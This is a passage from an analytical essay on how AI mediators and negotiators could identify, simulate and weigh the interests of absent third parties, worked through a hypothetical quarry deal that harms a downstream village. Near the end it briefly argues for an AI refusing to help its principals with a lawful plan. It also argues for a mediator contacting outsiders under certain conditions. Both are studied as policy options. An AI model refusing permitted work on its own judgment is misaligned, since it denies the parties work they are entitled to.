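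If half of the pairs chose plan X without the instruction and a quarter chose it with it, an experiment with about 60 negotiations in each condition would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The researchers could add a condition in which a single agent chooses the plan for both principals, to test whether bargaining itself affects the choice. That agent would need to make as many choices as the pairs do, or the comparison would have the same flaw as the one with the mice.

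## Whether an AI can identify absent parties and speak for them

An experimenter can tell the agents that plan X reduces the village's payoff by 80. In real talks, somebody has to find that out, and Stulberg thought no mediator could, because a mediator does not know who the absent people are or what they would have said. To meet his objection, an AI would have to identify the people an agreement affects, estimate what they want and put their case to the parties. Researchers have tested all three abilities, but mostly outside negotiations.

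### Finding out who is affected

Language models can quickly list a project's stakeholders, but the lists tend to have many gaps, though few errors. Ofsa and Topcu (2025), in *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks*, asked ChatGPT-3.5 in 25 separate conversations to name the stakeholders in a crewed mission to the dwarf planet Ceres, and compared each answer with their own list of twelve. On average, the model named 6.76 of the twelve and 0.2 wrong ones. It always named NASA's administrators, but it named the astronauts only about half the time and never named the environment they would have to survive in, although the prompt mentioned environmental factors as possible stakeholders.

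ChatGPT-3.5 is very old by now, so the pattern of its mistakes is more useful than its score. Ofsa and Topcu suspect that the model learned engineers' tendency to list only people and organisations. Asking again can recover groups that a model sometimes lists, but not groups that it never lists. If a model lists a group in half of its answers, five independent answers will all miss that group only about 3% of the time.

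Other researchers have compared language models' answers with news coverage. *Evaluating the Capabilities of LLMs for Supporting Anticipatory Impact Assessment* (2024) sorted the AI harms that journalists had reported into ten categories and checked which ones language models also produced. The models covered most categories, but GPT-4 missed two, including the safety of autonomous machines. In a related paper, *Towards Leveraging News Media to Support Impact Assessment of AI Technologies* (2024), GPT-4 was asked about driverless cars and listed the taxi and truck drivers who would lose their jobs, while a small model trained on news reports listed accidents. A mediator who relied on GPT-4's answer would have overlooked the pedestrians. News coverage also has gaps, and may never mention a village of a few hundred people.

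*Small-world Networks of Agents Brainstorm AI Risks* (Zhou, Bogucka and Quercia, 2026) describes a system that searches for less obvious groups. It starts with five roles, such as developers and regulators, and asks a language model, in each role, who else the product affects or who has influence over it. It merges near-duplicates and repeats the question for each new role until no more turn up or it reaches a set limit. Human assessors do much the same when they ask each interviewee for more names, but here a model supplies every answer. Agents playing these roles then pass lists of risks to one another. In a trial about companion chatbots, the agent playing a product manager raised compatibility with existing infrastructure, and the agent playing a parent raised the risk that a user would come to rely on the chatbot and fail to develop real friendships. Expert raters considered the second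 risk far less obvious.

Zhou and colleagues checked the results against 244 risks that 45 AI practitioners had listed in workshops. Only 108 of these (44%) matched anything the AI systems had produced. The quality ratings covered only the matches, so they don't measure the quality of the AI's other ideas.

The AI's list worked better as a starting point for people. Zhou and colleagues split 40 young chatbot users, most from non-Western backgrounds, into eleven teams to look for risks. Six teams started from the AI's list and five from the practitioners' list. The teams that started from the AI's list found more risks, especially indirect ones. Eleven teams is a small sample, but a mediator could easily copy the method by showing the parties a list of possible outsiders and asking who is missing.

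Someone may also cut absent parties from the list after an AI has identified them. Tantalaki (2025), in *ECHO*, asked a language model who might have a stake in a system that screens job applicants. The model's answer included trade unions and rival companies that might feel pressure to adopt the same practice. To keep a survey manageable, Tantalaki kept only the developer, the hiring company and two groups of applicants. That was reasonable for a survey, but a mediator who made the same cut would leave out several of the outsiders the model had identified.

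None of these studies gave a model a draft agreement and asked whom it would harm. Identifying those people may be the easier task in the quarry case, since a map shows who lives downstream and water records show who draws from the river. The rival in Aghion and Bolton's penalty contract case would not appear on any map, because it has not yet entered the market.

### Estimating what they want

An AI can guess, without speaking to the villagers, that few of them want dirty water. It is harder to guess whether they would prefer plan Y with a payment of 15 or plan Z with no payment. On the example's figures, the payment leaves them 5 better off, but a villager who thinks the river should not be traded for money would still choose Z.

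Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) suggests how hard it is for an agent to guess what people want even after interviewing them, which it can't do with an absent party. Employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, talked to Claude for five minutes about what they liked to read, and had an agent trade for them. Each person also ranked ten books. The agents put 61% of the pairs of books in the same order as the people they represented, compared with 50% for random guessing. Anthropic calls this surprisingly good for such a short chat, but it also found that the market fell short mostly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented, and much less because of how the agents traded.

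Longer interviews produce better predictions. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. A model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the paper's latest version) then predicted each person's answers to questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes.

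| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| The commonest answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographic facts about the person | 60.4% |
| The person's interview | 69.4% |
| The person's interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

With only demographic facts, such as age, race and politics, the model did barely better than if it had predicted the same answer for everyone. A mediator who has census data on the village but has never spoken to anyone there is in roughly the same position. Even a fairly short conversation would help. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview, leaving about 24 minutes' worth, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%.

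The interviews did not help with choices about money. Participants played five games for real stakes, such as deciding how much to give a stranger or pay into a common fund. No version of the simulation predicted their choices clearly better than assuming that everyone would choose the average. The simulated people also favored whatever earned them the most too strongly. Negotiations involve many choices like these, and if the same bias appears there, a model of the village will accept money for polluted water more readily than many villagers would.

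Some researchers call a model built to imitate a particular person a "digital twin". Peng and colleagues (2025) compared such twins with the real people in 19 studies and found an average correlation of only about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. Park and colleagues repeated several of these tests. A simulation based on demographic facts agreed with the real person on 61% of answers and with a generic simulation on 75%. Adding the person's interview and survey answers raised agreement with the person to 73% and lowered agreement with the generic simulation to 64%.

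A mediator may need to know only how the village as a whole would answer, and models do better with groups. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) reports a system that correctly predicted the direction of differences between groups 84.3% of the time, compared with 76.8% for a statistical model based on demographics. The system had seen these types of survey in training. On new questions, about 4.7% of its simulated answers would have had to change to match the real distribution, compared with 3.7% and 3.3% for two general-purpose Claude models. These errors are all small, but national surveys cover familiar subjects, and nobody has surveyed this village about a quarry.

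Simulations that are accurate on average can also miss the people with the most to lose. Opinions in Park and colleagues' demographic simulations varied only 70% as much as real ones. *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2025) gives two reasons to expect distortion. Online text seldom records who wrote it, so a model answering as a blind person may repeat what sighted people write about blindness. Training also rewards likely answers, which makes simulated members of a group sound alike. The researchers compared four models with 3,200 people across 16 identities and found both problems. If 30 of the village's 400 households depend on wells and the rest have mains water, a model asked to answer as a typical villager will probably answer as someone with mains water every time.

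### Speaking for them

In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) count a model as a good representative of someone if the group's decision procedure produces the same outcome with the model as it would with the person. They fine-tuned language models to stand in for individuals in groups seeking consensus, and found that this could work.

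Their definition assumes that the procedure gives the person represented some influence. If the firm and the council can sign plan X whatever the village wants, a representative that stays silent passes the test, because the outcome is the same as if the villagers had taken part themselves. An AI can therefore represent the village faithfully and still be useless to it, unless the firm and the council have to respond to what the AI says.

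People sometimes give weight to others who have no power over them if someone in the group speaks for those others. In *Negotiating with the future* (Kamijo, Komiya et al., 2016), groups of three played a game in which each group stood for one generation. A group could take about a third more money by leaving every later group with less to choose from. About 28% of groups chose the sustainable option, compared with 60% of groups in which one member was assigned to speak for future generations.

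These proxies didn't have to guess what later groups would value, because everyone in the game wanted more money. They were also human members of the group who had a say in its decision. An AI proxy with no say in the deal might get a weaker response, particularly from a firm with millions at stake.

Refugees, unlike people in the future, can complain about how a proxy portrays them. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025) describes two AI characters created at United Nations University. Amina is a Sudanese refugee in the Metche camp in Chad, and Abdalla is a commander in the Rapid Support Forces, one side in Sudan's civil war. AI "anthropologist agents" gathered background material, which a language model draws on to answer questions in character.

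In 404 Media's *The UN Made AI-Generated Refugees*, a reporter asks Amina, an AI avatar of a refugee, how she came to the camp. The avatar describes a terrifying journey from the town of Al Junaynah in June 2023. Amina never made that journey, though real people did, and a listener cannot tell which details come from refugees and which the model made up. According to Briefly's *A United Nations research institute created an AI refugee avatar*, a summary of a TechCrunch report, people who tried the avatars objected that refugees should speak for themselves.

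The objection is strong, since the camp is a known place and its residents can answer questions. UNU-CPR, the university's policy research centre, presents the characters as a way to start a discussion about safeguards rather than as a finished product, and Albrecht called them a conceptual exploration. He recommends that refugee-led organisations from Darfur review and approve a character like Amina. Their review would make the character more accurate, but a mediator who had already reached such an organisation could invite it to the talks instead.

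### What legal guardians have that an AI proxy lacks

Courts and legislatures have long appointed people to speak for those who cannot speak for themselves, as when a court gives a child a guardian ad litem. In New Zealand, Māori pursued claims to the Whanganui River for well over a century. A 2017 law then made the river a legal person and created an office of two people to act and speak for it. The table compares both arrangements with an AI that private parties ask to speak for an absent village.

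| | Child's guardian ad litem | Whanganui River's guardians | AI proxy in private talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A court chooses the guardian | Māori tribes with interests in the river nominate one and the government nominates the other | The parties or the mediator's developer choose the AI |
| Duties | Investigate and recommend what is best for the child | Act in the river's interests, following values set out in the law | Follow whatever instructions the AI receives |
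| Removal | The court can replace the guardian | The nominators can choose someone else when a three-year term ends | The parties or the developer can switch it off |

Unlike a guardian, the AI proxy must be acceptable to the other side to keep its role. The quarry firm could object to a troublesome proxy and ask for another, much as the consensus-building rules would let the firm veto a human spokesperson. A court, a regulator or the village's own council could choose the AI instead and publish its instructions.

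Guardians also have ways of finding out when they are wrong. A child's guardian can visit the child and talk to parents and teachers, and in many places must tell the court if the child wants something different from what the guardian recommends. A judge often has to approve any settlement of the child's claim. The Whanganui guardians must report to the tribes, whose members live beside the river and know it well. An AI that only reads documents about the village has none of these checks.

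Legal standing also gives guardians some leverage. The river can go to court in its own name, so a company that ignores the river's guardians risks a lawsuit. If an AI proxy has no comparable leverage, the firm can hear it out and sign plan X anyway.

### Whom to contact and whom to model

An AI mediator should contact any absent party that has an organisation or an address, because simulating that party would add needless errors. A neighbouring school district can explain its own position, and so can the village if someone asks its council.

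The usual reason for not consulting the villagers will be secrecy. The firm may not want them to know about the quarry yet, and a mediator that contacts them without permission breaks a promise to the firm. The mediator could ask for permission at the start, before the parties have confided anything, or ask the villagers how they use the river without mentioning the plan. If the parties refuse both, a model of the villagers' views is better than nothing, because the mediator could at least use it to warn the parties that the village will probably object. The mediator should present this as its own guess, because calling it the village's view would suggest that somebody had asked the villagers.

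Simulation will also tempt people because it is cheap. Wang and colleagues quote Geddes's warning that letting people make their own decisions will seem more and more expensive as prediction gets cheaper. But asking people has become cheaper too. Park and colleagues used an AI interviewer to hold more than a thousand long conversations. The same technology could be used to call 50 of the village's 400 households, chosen at random, and ask whether they would accept plan Y with a payment of 15. The margin of error on the share who said yes would be about 13 percentage points. For a village that nobody has ever surveyed, that is probably more reliable than a simulation, and the sample would probably include some of the households with wells.

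If the absent parties are the millions of people who buy a medicine, the mediator could consult a patients' group and interview a sample of buyers. A model could suggest questions and point out kinds of patients the sample had missed.

Modelling is hardest to avoid for animals and for people who will live downstream in fifty years. Infants are a middle case, since a parent or guardian can usually speak for them, though parents' interests may conflict with the child's. An AI can be fairly confident about the basic needs of all three groups. Future villagers will need safe water, for example, and fish need oxygen in it. The AI has far less basis for claiming that the villagers would accept a dirtier river in return for a richer town, and it should keep such guesses separate from what it knows about needs.

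### Finding the mistakes

The simplest way for the mediator to check a model of the village before relying on it is to predict how the 50 households will answer and compare the predictions with their actual answers. It should check the households with wells separately, since a model could be accurate overall and still be wrong about every one of them. A wrong estimate of the village's loss can change which plan looks best.

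Developers could run a similar check before release by removing one party from a scored exercise like the airport game and having the AI work out who is missing and how that party would rank the possible deals. They would need new exercises. Any current model will name the tribes if someone asks who was absent from the Colorado River talks in 1922, because its training data includes a century of later writing about the talks, which the negotiators didn't have.

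Using one model for every role would make mistakes harder to notice. Since similar agents tend to make similar choices, the firm's agent, the mediator and the village's proxy may all overlook the same group. Using another developer's model as the proxy would probably help, though models trained on much the same text will share some gaps in what they know.

An AI can also make its errors easier to find by stating what it does not know. *EJAI* (2026) describes a tool for people who live near proposed data centres. In one example, a resident of Orange County, North Carolina, asks how a data centre would affect water and electricity costs. The tool cites local testimony about the river and reports that it has no evidence on electricity bills for that site. The resident can then ask simulated characters, such as an environmental advocate and a company executive, to discuss the trade-offs. The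 resident can also look up the sources the characters cite and prepare a question for a real public meeting. A mediator in the quarry talks could likewise report that it has figures for the river's flow but has not spoken to anyone who drinks from it.

These checks all rely on someone who can answer now. Nobody can correct a model of the people who will live downstream in fifty years until those people are alive, and by then a correction will help them only if the agreement still allows changes.

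## Five rules for weighing absent interests, applied to one deal

Even if an AI in the quarry talks has identified the affected village and has good estimates of its losses, it still needs a rule for using those estimates. The positions described so far suggest at least five rules.

Under a parties-only rule, the AI looks for the lawful plan with the largest joint gain. That is plan X, worth 100 to the firm and the council.

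A no-harm rule excludes any plan that leaves an outsider worse off than no deal would, even if the parties offer to compensate the outsider. This excludes plans X and Y, leaving plan Z, worth 60.

A compensation rule allows any plan as long as the parties pay in full for the harm it causes. After paying the village, they would keep 20 under X, 70 under Y and 60 under Z, so they choose Y and pay 10. If the rule required only that they could afford to pay, they would choose X and keep 100 without actually paying, leaving the village with its loss of 80.

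A weighted-sum rule multiplies the village's loss by a weight, w, and subtracts the result from the joint gain. Plan X then scores 100 − 80w, Y scores 80 − 10w and Z scores 60. X and Y tie when w is 2/7, or about 0.29, and Y and Z tie when w is 2. The AI therefore picks X if w is below 2/7, Y if w is between 2/7 and 2, and Z if w is above 2.

Finally, a full-seat rule gives the village a veto and an equal share of the gains, as in Nash's solution for three parties with side payments. The parties carry out plan Y, the firm pays the village 21⅔, and the council pays the village 11⅔, so each party ends up with 23⅓.

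| Rule | Plan | Firm and council together | Village | Cost to the firm and council, compared with X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parties only | X | 100 | −80 | 0 |
| No harm | Z | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| Compensation | Y | 70 | 0 | 30 |
| Weighted sum, w = 1 | Y | 80 | −10 | 20 |
| Full seat | Y | 46⅔ | 23⅓ | 53⅓ |

Three of the rules lead to the same quarry with the same water treatment and differ only in who pays for it. The village does so well with a full seat because it can veto even plan Z, which does not affect it. If the firm and the council could sign Z without the village's consent, they would already have 30 each, and Y would add only 10. Splitting that 10 equally among the three would give the village 3⅓.

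With a high weight, the weighted sum can lead the AI to pick a deal that leaves everyone worse off than another would. If w is above 2, the AI picks Z, but under Y with a payment of 15 to the village, the parties would keep 65 instead of 60 and the village would gain 5 instead of breaking even. Where villagers would accept money, a payment protects them and leaves the parties with more than a high weight does.

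### Building the weight into an AI's training

AI researchers have already tried a version of the weighted sum. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, applied it to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. One agent does its task, and others then have to use whatever it leaves behind. At each step, the agent's reward is

α₁ · r₁(s, a, s′)

where r₁ is the ordinary reward for taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. When the task ends, the agent also receives

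γ · α₂ · Σ P(V) · V(s′)

Each V is a possible account of how well others could do starting from the situation the agent leaves behind, and P(V) is the probability that it is right. The factor γ discounts later rewards. Alamdari and colleagues call α₁ and α₂ "caring coefficients". If α₁ is 1 and there is no discount, α₂ plays the same role as w.

In one of their simulations, two agents work at the same time and each needs the only key to a factory. The first agent's reward includes the second's, multiplied by α₂. When α₂ is below about 0.011, the first agent leaves with the key, and the second can't finish its task and scores −123. Above that threshold, the first agent takes one extra step to return the key, and the second scores −33. The threshold is 1/90 because returning the key lowers the first agent's own score by 1 and raises the second's by 90. The quarry threshold of 2/7 comes from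 the same calculation, since moving from X to Y leaves the parties 20 worse off and the village 70 better off.

Giving one outsider more weight can hurt another. In a second example, an agent takes a shortcut through Alice's garden when it gives her no weight, and goes around it when her weight is 1. When her weight is 10, the agent builds a fence at a cost of 50, which forces Bob to take the long way too.

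*Be Considerate* also includes a version that penalises losses to others but gives no credit for helping them. Unlike the no-harm rule, it lets a large enough gain outweigh the penalty. In the quarry talks, it would give the same results as the ordinary weighted sum because none of the plans benefits the village. Another version uses the worst account that has any chance of being true, so an AI that did not know whether the villagers drank from wells would assume that they did.

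Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge that people's gains may be on very different scales and that the right coefficients may be hard to find. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) describes a related method that avoids choosing a fixed weight. The system adjusts its caution as it works to keep violations below a chosen rate. That could suit a mediator with thousands of small cases whose effects show up quickly, but it would help much less with pollution that takes fifty years to reach the river.

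### When the estimates are wrong

The parties-only rule needs no estimate of the village's loss, but the other rules do. With w = 1, plan Y scores 70, so the AI will wrongly choose X if it estimates X's harm at less than 30. The true harm is 80, so choosing X lowers the total for all three from 70 to 20. With a lower weight, smaller errors can lead to the wrong choice. If w is 0.5, any estimate below 50 leads to the same mistake.

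The compensation rule also fails at 30 if the AI sets the payment itself. With an estimate of 25, the parties would choose X, pay the village 25 and leave it 55 worse off. If the villagers had to agree to the payment, they would presumably refuse, which would reveal the mistake.

Overestimating harm does less damage in this deal than underestimating it. An AI with w = 1 that puts plan Y's harm above 20, twice the true figure, chooses Z, which lowers the total by 10. Choosing X by mistake lowers it by 50. An AI that is unsure should therefore lean towards the higher estimates of harm. Similarly, *The Green Book 2026*, HM Treasury's guide to judging UK government spending proposals, tells analysts to raise estimated costs and lower estimated benefits at the start, because planners are usually too optimistic. The size of the adjustment should be based on past forecasting errors. A mediator's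 developer could do the same, but only if somebody had measured how earlier deals affected outsiders.

The no-harm rule has the opposite weakness. If the AI believes that plan Z would harm the village by even 1, it has to reject all three plans, and the parties lose 60 over a harm that may not exist. Allowing a small amount of harm solves this. With a limit of 20, the AI would accept X only if it missed at least three quarters of the harm X does.

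### Exaggeration, and harm that money cannot repair

The villagers know the most about their own losses, but each rule gives them some reason to exaggerate. Under the weighted sum, they get no money, so they prefer Z to Y. If w is 1, they can get Z by claiming that they would lose more than 20 under Y.

Under the compensation rule, the villagers could claim nearly 20 instead of 10 and keep the difference, but if they claimed more, the parties would switch to Z. With a full seat, each extra unit the village claims raises its payment by two thirds of a unit, again until Z becomes the better plan. The firm is tempted instead to overstate the cost of water treatment. An engineer can check that cost and measure the pollution, but how much the villagers value the river is harder to check.

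Even an accurate payment may go to the wrong people. Suppose the 30 households with wells suffer all of the harm under plan Y, each losing a third of a unit. If the village divides the 10 units of compensation equally among its 400 households, each gets 0.025, so the harmed households recover less than a tenth of their losses even though the village as a whole has been fully compensated.

The compensation rule makes little sense for losses that money can't restore, such as a death from contaminated water or the extinction of a fish found only in that river. An AI could apply the no-harm rule to these and allow payment for other losses.

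Many others are merely hard to value. For these, HM Treasury recommends "switching values", the figures at which a decision would change. An analyst who cannot price a benefit can work out what it would have to be worth for the project to break even, then say whether it is likely to be worth that much. A mediator could likewise tell the parties that X has a higher total than Y only if the village's loss is below 30. People can often judge whether a poisoned river is worse than a loss of 30 without agreeing on an exact figure.

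### Who chooses the weight

The parties will want w below 2/7, and the villagers will want it above 2 if there are no payments, so somebody else may have to set it.

HM Treasury lets analysts give more weight to effects on poorer groups. The weight is the ratio of the national median income to the group's median income, raised to the power of 1.3. If the villagers' median income were half the national median, their weight would be 2^1.3, or about 2.46. With the parties' gains weighted at 1, the AI would then choose plan Z. If the villagers' median income equalled the national median, their weight would be 1 and the AI would choose plan Y. HM Treasury also requires analysts to show the unweighted results alongside the weighted ones, and an AI mediator could easily do the same.

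Official weights can change when the government does. The White House's *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation* (2025) ordered officials to replace the 2023 guidance on analysing regulations, which had allowed a similar weighting by income, with the 2003 version. Official weights can also exclude people abroad. The British guide measures effects on UK society, so a downstream village in another country might not count at all.

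Developers could set the weight themselves, but a mistake might then be hard to undo. *The Two Genie Game* (Lewis-Sandy, 2026) models a village with two genies. One grants wishes in whatever way pleases the person asking. The other first scores each wish for harm, and may change or refuse it. Villagers compare experiences and sometimes switch. Under certain conditions, once enough of them use the second genie, the rest almost always follow, and nobody goes back. This reduces harm if that genie's weights match what the village cares about, but otherwise it leaves everyone stuck with a system that makes the village worse off. The result is purely theoretical, but it supports requiring a review of any weight on a set date.

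The model also depends on the users living in the village that suffers the harm. The quarry firm's managers may live far from the river, and would then have less reason to switch.

The people affected could have a say in how the AI measures their loss, even if they do not set w. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) suggests that members of a group could vote to combine their different values into one. Villagers who want clean water above all else and villagers who want jobs would then decide between themselves how to balance the two, so the AI would not have to guess.

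The public may find a fixed limit easier to accept than any weight. *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026) reports an experiment in which 302 people judged an AI that either made moral decisions or checked that others complied with moral standards. People found the checking role more acceptable, often because they thought an AI had no hidden motives. If this carries over to negotiation, people would be more comfortable with an AI that enforces a published limit on harm than with one that weighs the firm's profit against the village's water.

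### Whether the parties would use such an AI

The compensation rule costs the firm and the council 30 compared with the parties-only rule. If they can choose their mediator, they have two possible reasons to accept that cost.

One is the risk that somebody will stop plan X. If the village has probability p of blocking it and leaving the parties with nothing, X is worth 100(1 − p) to them on average, which is less than 70 when p is above 0.3. The threshold is 0.4 for the no-harm rule and about 0.53 for a full seat.

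These figures combine the firm and the council, but each will look at its own share. If the firm pays the village all of the 10, it keeps 35 and will prefer X unless p is above about 0.42. If the firm pays 3 and the council pays 7, both have a threshold of 0.3. A mediator can therefore make protection easier to accept by dividing its cost carefully.

The other reason is that the benefit of the AI's help may outweigh the loss from following the rule. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) gives a rough idea of this benefit from an experiment in which 243 people traded coloured chips in groups of three. In earlier research, groups without AI had achieved 53.7% of the possible gains. Groups whose members could let an AI trade for them did 8.4 percentage points better, although this difference was not statistically significant after a correction for multiple comparisons.

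At those rates, parties who bargain over plan X for the quarry without help would get about 54. With the AI and the compensation rule, they would get 62% of 70, or about 43, so they would do better alone. The AI would have to achieve about 77% of the possible gains to be worth using. Trading chips is very different from planning a quarry, so these figures are only illustrative. But if another developer offers equally good help without the rule, better service won't make up for the 30.

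*Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, 2026) models a similar problem. People meet in pairs, and each uses either an AI that can only cooperate or one that leaves its user free to cheat. Some people are selfish, while others will cooperate if they expect the same in return. The restricted AI helps the second group because the other side can see that the AI will cooperate. But selfish people take advantage of it and earn more. Ao and Wu assume that the type of person who earns more becomes more common, so cooperative people dwindle and demand for the restricted AI eventually disappears. In one example, nobody uses it once cooperative people make up a sixth of the population or less.

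The outcome can change if people may refuse to deal with anyone whose AI is unrestricted. One stable outcome is then that everyone, including selfish people, adopts a restricted AI, because they would otherwise have no partners. Ao and Wu show that worse outcomes are still possible.

This remedy is hard to apply to the quarry. In the model, the potential victim is the other party and can refuse the deal, but the village has no such power because it is not a party to the quarry deal. The council has no reason to refuse on the village's behalf, since the council also does best under X. A law could give it a reason by allowing public bodies to negotiate only with agents that follow the compensation rule. The firm would then need such an agent to deal with the council.

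### Measures that cost the parties less

An AI can also protect outsiders without deciding how much their interests count. *Choose Your Agent* suggests that people would welcome this. When participants were asked which kind of help they would want next time, 44% chose an AI that recommended moves and left the decision to them, and 19% chose one that acted for them.

Disclosure is the least demanding rule for the parties. The mediator writes the village's estimated loss into the agreement. Suppose this raises the chance that someone blocks X from 10% to 30%, and that nobody would oppose Y. The firm prefers Y once that chance passes 25%, and the council once it passes 12.5%, so both would switch to Y without a rule requiring it. If nobody has the power to block X, or nobody outside reads the agreement, disclosure may embarrass the parties but does little else.

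Notice and comment goes further, because the villagers hear of the plan before anyone signs and have time to reply. Their replies would be most useful where the AI has made a large mistake. If it had estimated X's harm at 25, a few letters from households with wells might correct the estimate. The parties could still ignore the replies.

Under outside ratification, a regulator or the village's own council must approve the deal. How much this helps depends on what the outside body can do. If it can only accept or reject a finished draft, the parties will offer plan Y and slightly more than 10, which is close to what the compensation rule gives. If it can send the draft back with demands, it might get almost 20.

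The AI can also refuse to help with plan X. The parties can still write the agreement themselves, so refusal will move them to Y only if they value the AI's help at more than 20. Refusal works better if many developers refuse the same thing, and it is fairer if the AI tells the parties at the start what it won't help with, before anyone has spent time or shared secrets.

### What a negotiator can do

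A mediator can propose any of these measures to both parties, and can make notice to outsiders a condition of taking the job. The quarry firm's own negotiator cannot tell the villagers about the plan or promise them money without the firm's permission. But it can tell the firm what X would do to the village, warn it about the risk of a lawsuit, recommend Y, and ask for authority to offer a payment.

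A negotiator has one power that a mediator lacks. Every plan needs both parties' consent, so the firm's agent can block X by refusing it. But the firm may lose a lot by this. Once the council's agent realises that the firm's agent has ruled out X, it can insist that the firm pay the village the full 10. The firm would accept, because it would keep 35, compared with only 30 under plan Z. The council would still get its 35 from Y. A firm that expects this has good reason to choose a less scrupulous agent, unless the council's agent follows the same rule.

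When an agent serves only one side, the result of a weighted sum also depends on which side that is. Suppose a developer tells all its negotiators to add their own principal's gain to the village's loss, with w = 1. The firm's agent scores Y at 35 and Z at 30, so it argues for Y. The council's agent scores Y at 25 and Z at 30, so it argues for Z. They disagree despite identical instructions because the firm gains much more than the council from a full-sized pit. A developer would therefore need to test a weight in each role, or use a limit on harm, which excludes the same plans whoever the agent represents.

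### Rules for choosing agents and enforcing deals

If firms keep choosing agents without protective rules, somebody could try to influence that choice. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2026), in *Agentic AI Design Should be Mediated to Promote Social Welfare*, propose influencing the choice of AI agents in general. They treat that choice as a game, because how well an agent does depends on which agents the others choose. A mediator, such as the platform where the agents meet, could ban some options, subsidise others, recommend a combination or control what information people have.

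In one of Madmon and Tennenholtz's examples, two people choose agents to bargain over a contract, and the second can add a tool that looks up market prices. Without intervention, both pick cheap models, the second adds the tool, and their payoffs total 7.80. If the platform bans the tool, the total rises to 8.47, although the second person gets slightly less. In their analysis of data on real language models bargaining with one another, discount vouchers for people who followed the platform's recommendations raised the total by about 30%, at a cost of about a tenth of the original total.

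They mostly define social welfare as the sum of the players' payoffs. By that definition, the best agents for the quarry talks are those that agree on X. Madmon and Tennenholtz recognise that mediation can affect people outside the game, and suggest modelling them as additional players. Their examples are companies that supply tools, data or models, but the village could be added in the same way. If its payoff counted equally, the platform would favour agents that agree on Y. Someone would still have to notice the village and estimate its loss before the platform set its rules.

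Contracts between AI agents raise the same question. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), pairs of language models played a game in which each had to cross a board of red and blue squares. Each move uses up a chip of the matching colour, and most boards require chips that only the other player has. The models could promise to use their own chips for each other's moves, but could break those promises. In some games, they could first negotiate a contract that a program enforced.

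With these contracts, the players' combined score rose from 77% to 89% of the maximum. On boards where only one player needed help, the weaker player's score rose by 68%. Wyse and colleagues also measured inequality between the players and whether both did better than they could have alone. All of these measures cover only the two players, so a contract that helped them by blocking a third person's path would count as a success. The chip-trading experiment by Zhu and colleagues comes closer to counting outsiders, because the group's score includes all three people. Each trade involves two of them and changes what the third can trade for later.

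Enforceable contracts could still be useful to the village. In one version of the board game, a player promises the other some of the points for finishing, and the program transfers them automatically. A quarry agreement could work the same way, with the village's 10 released on the day digging starts. The villagers would not have to trust the firm or go to court for the money. But a program would enforce plan X just as reliably, holding the council to the deal even if it later learned what was happening to the river.
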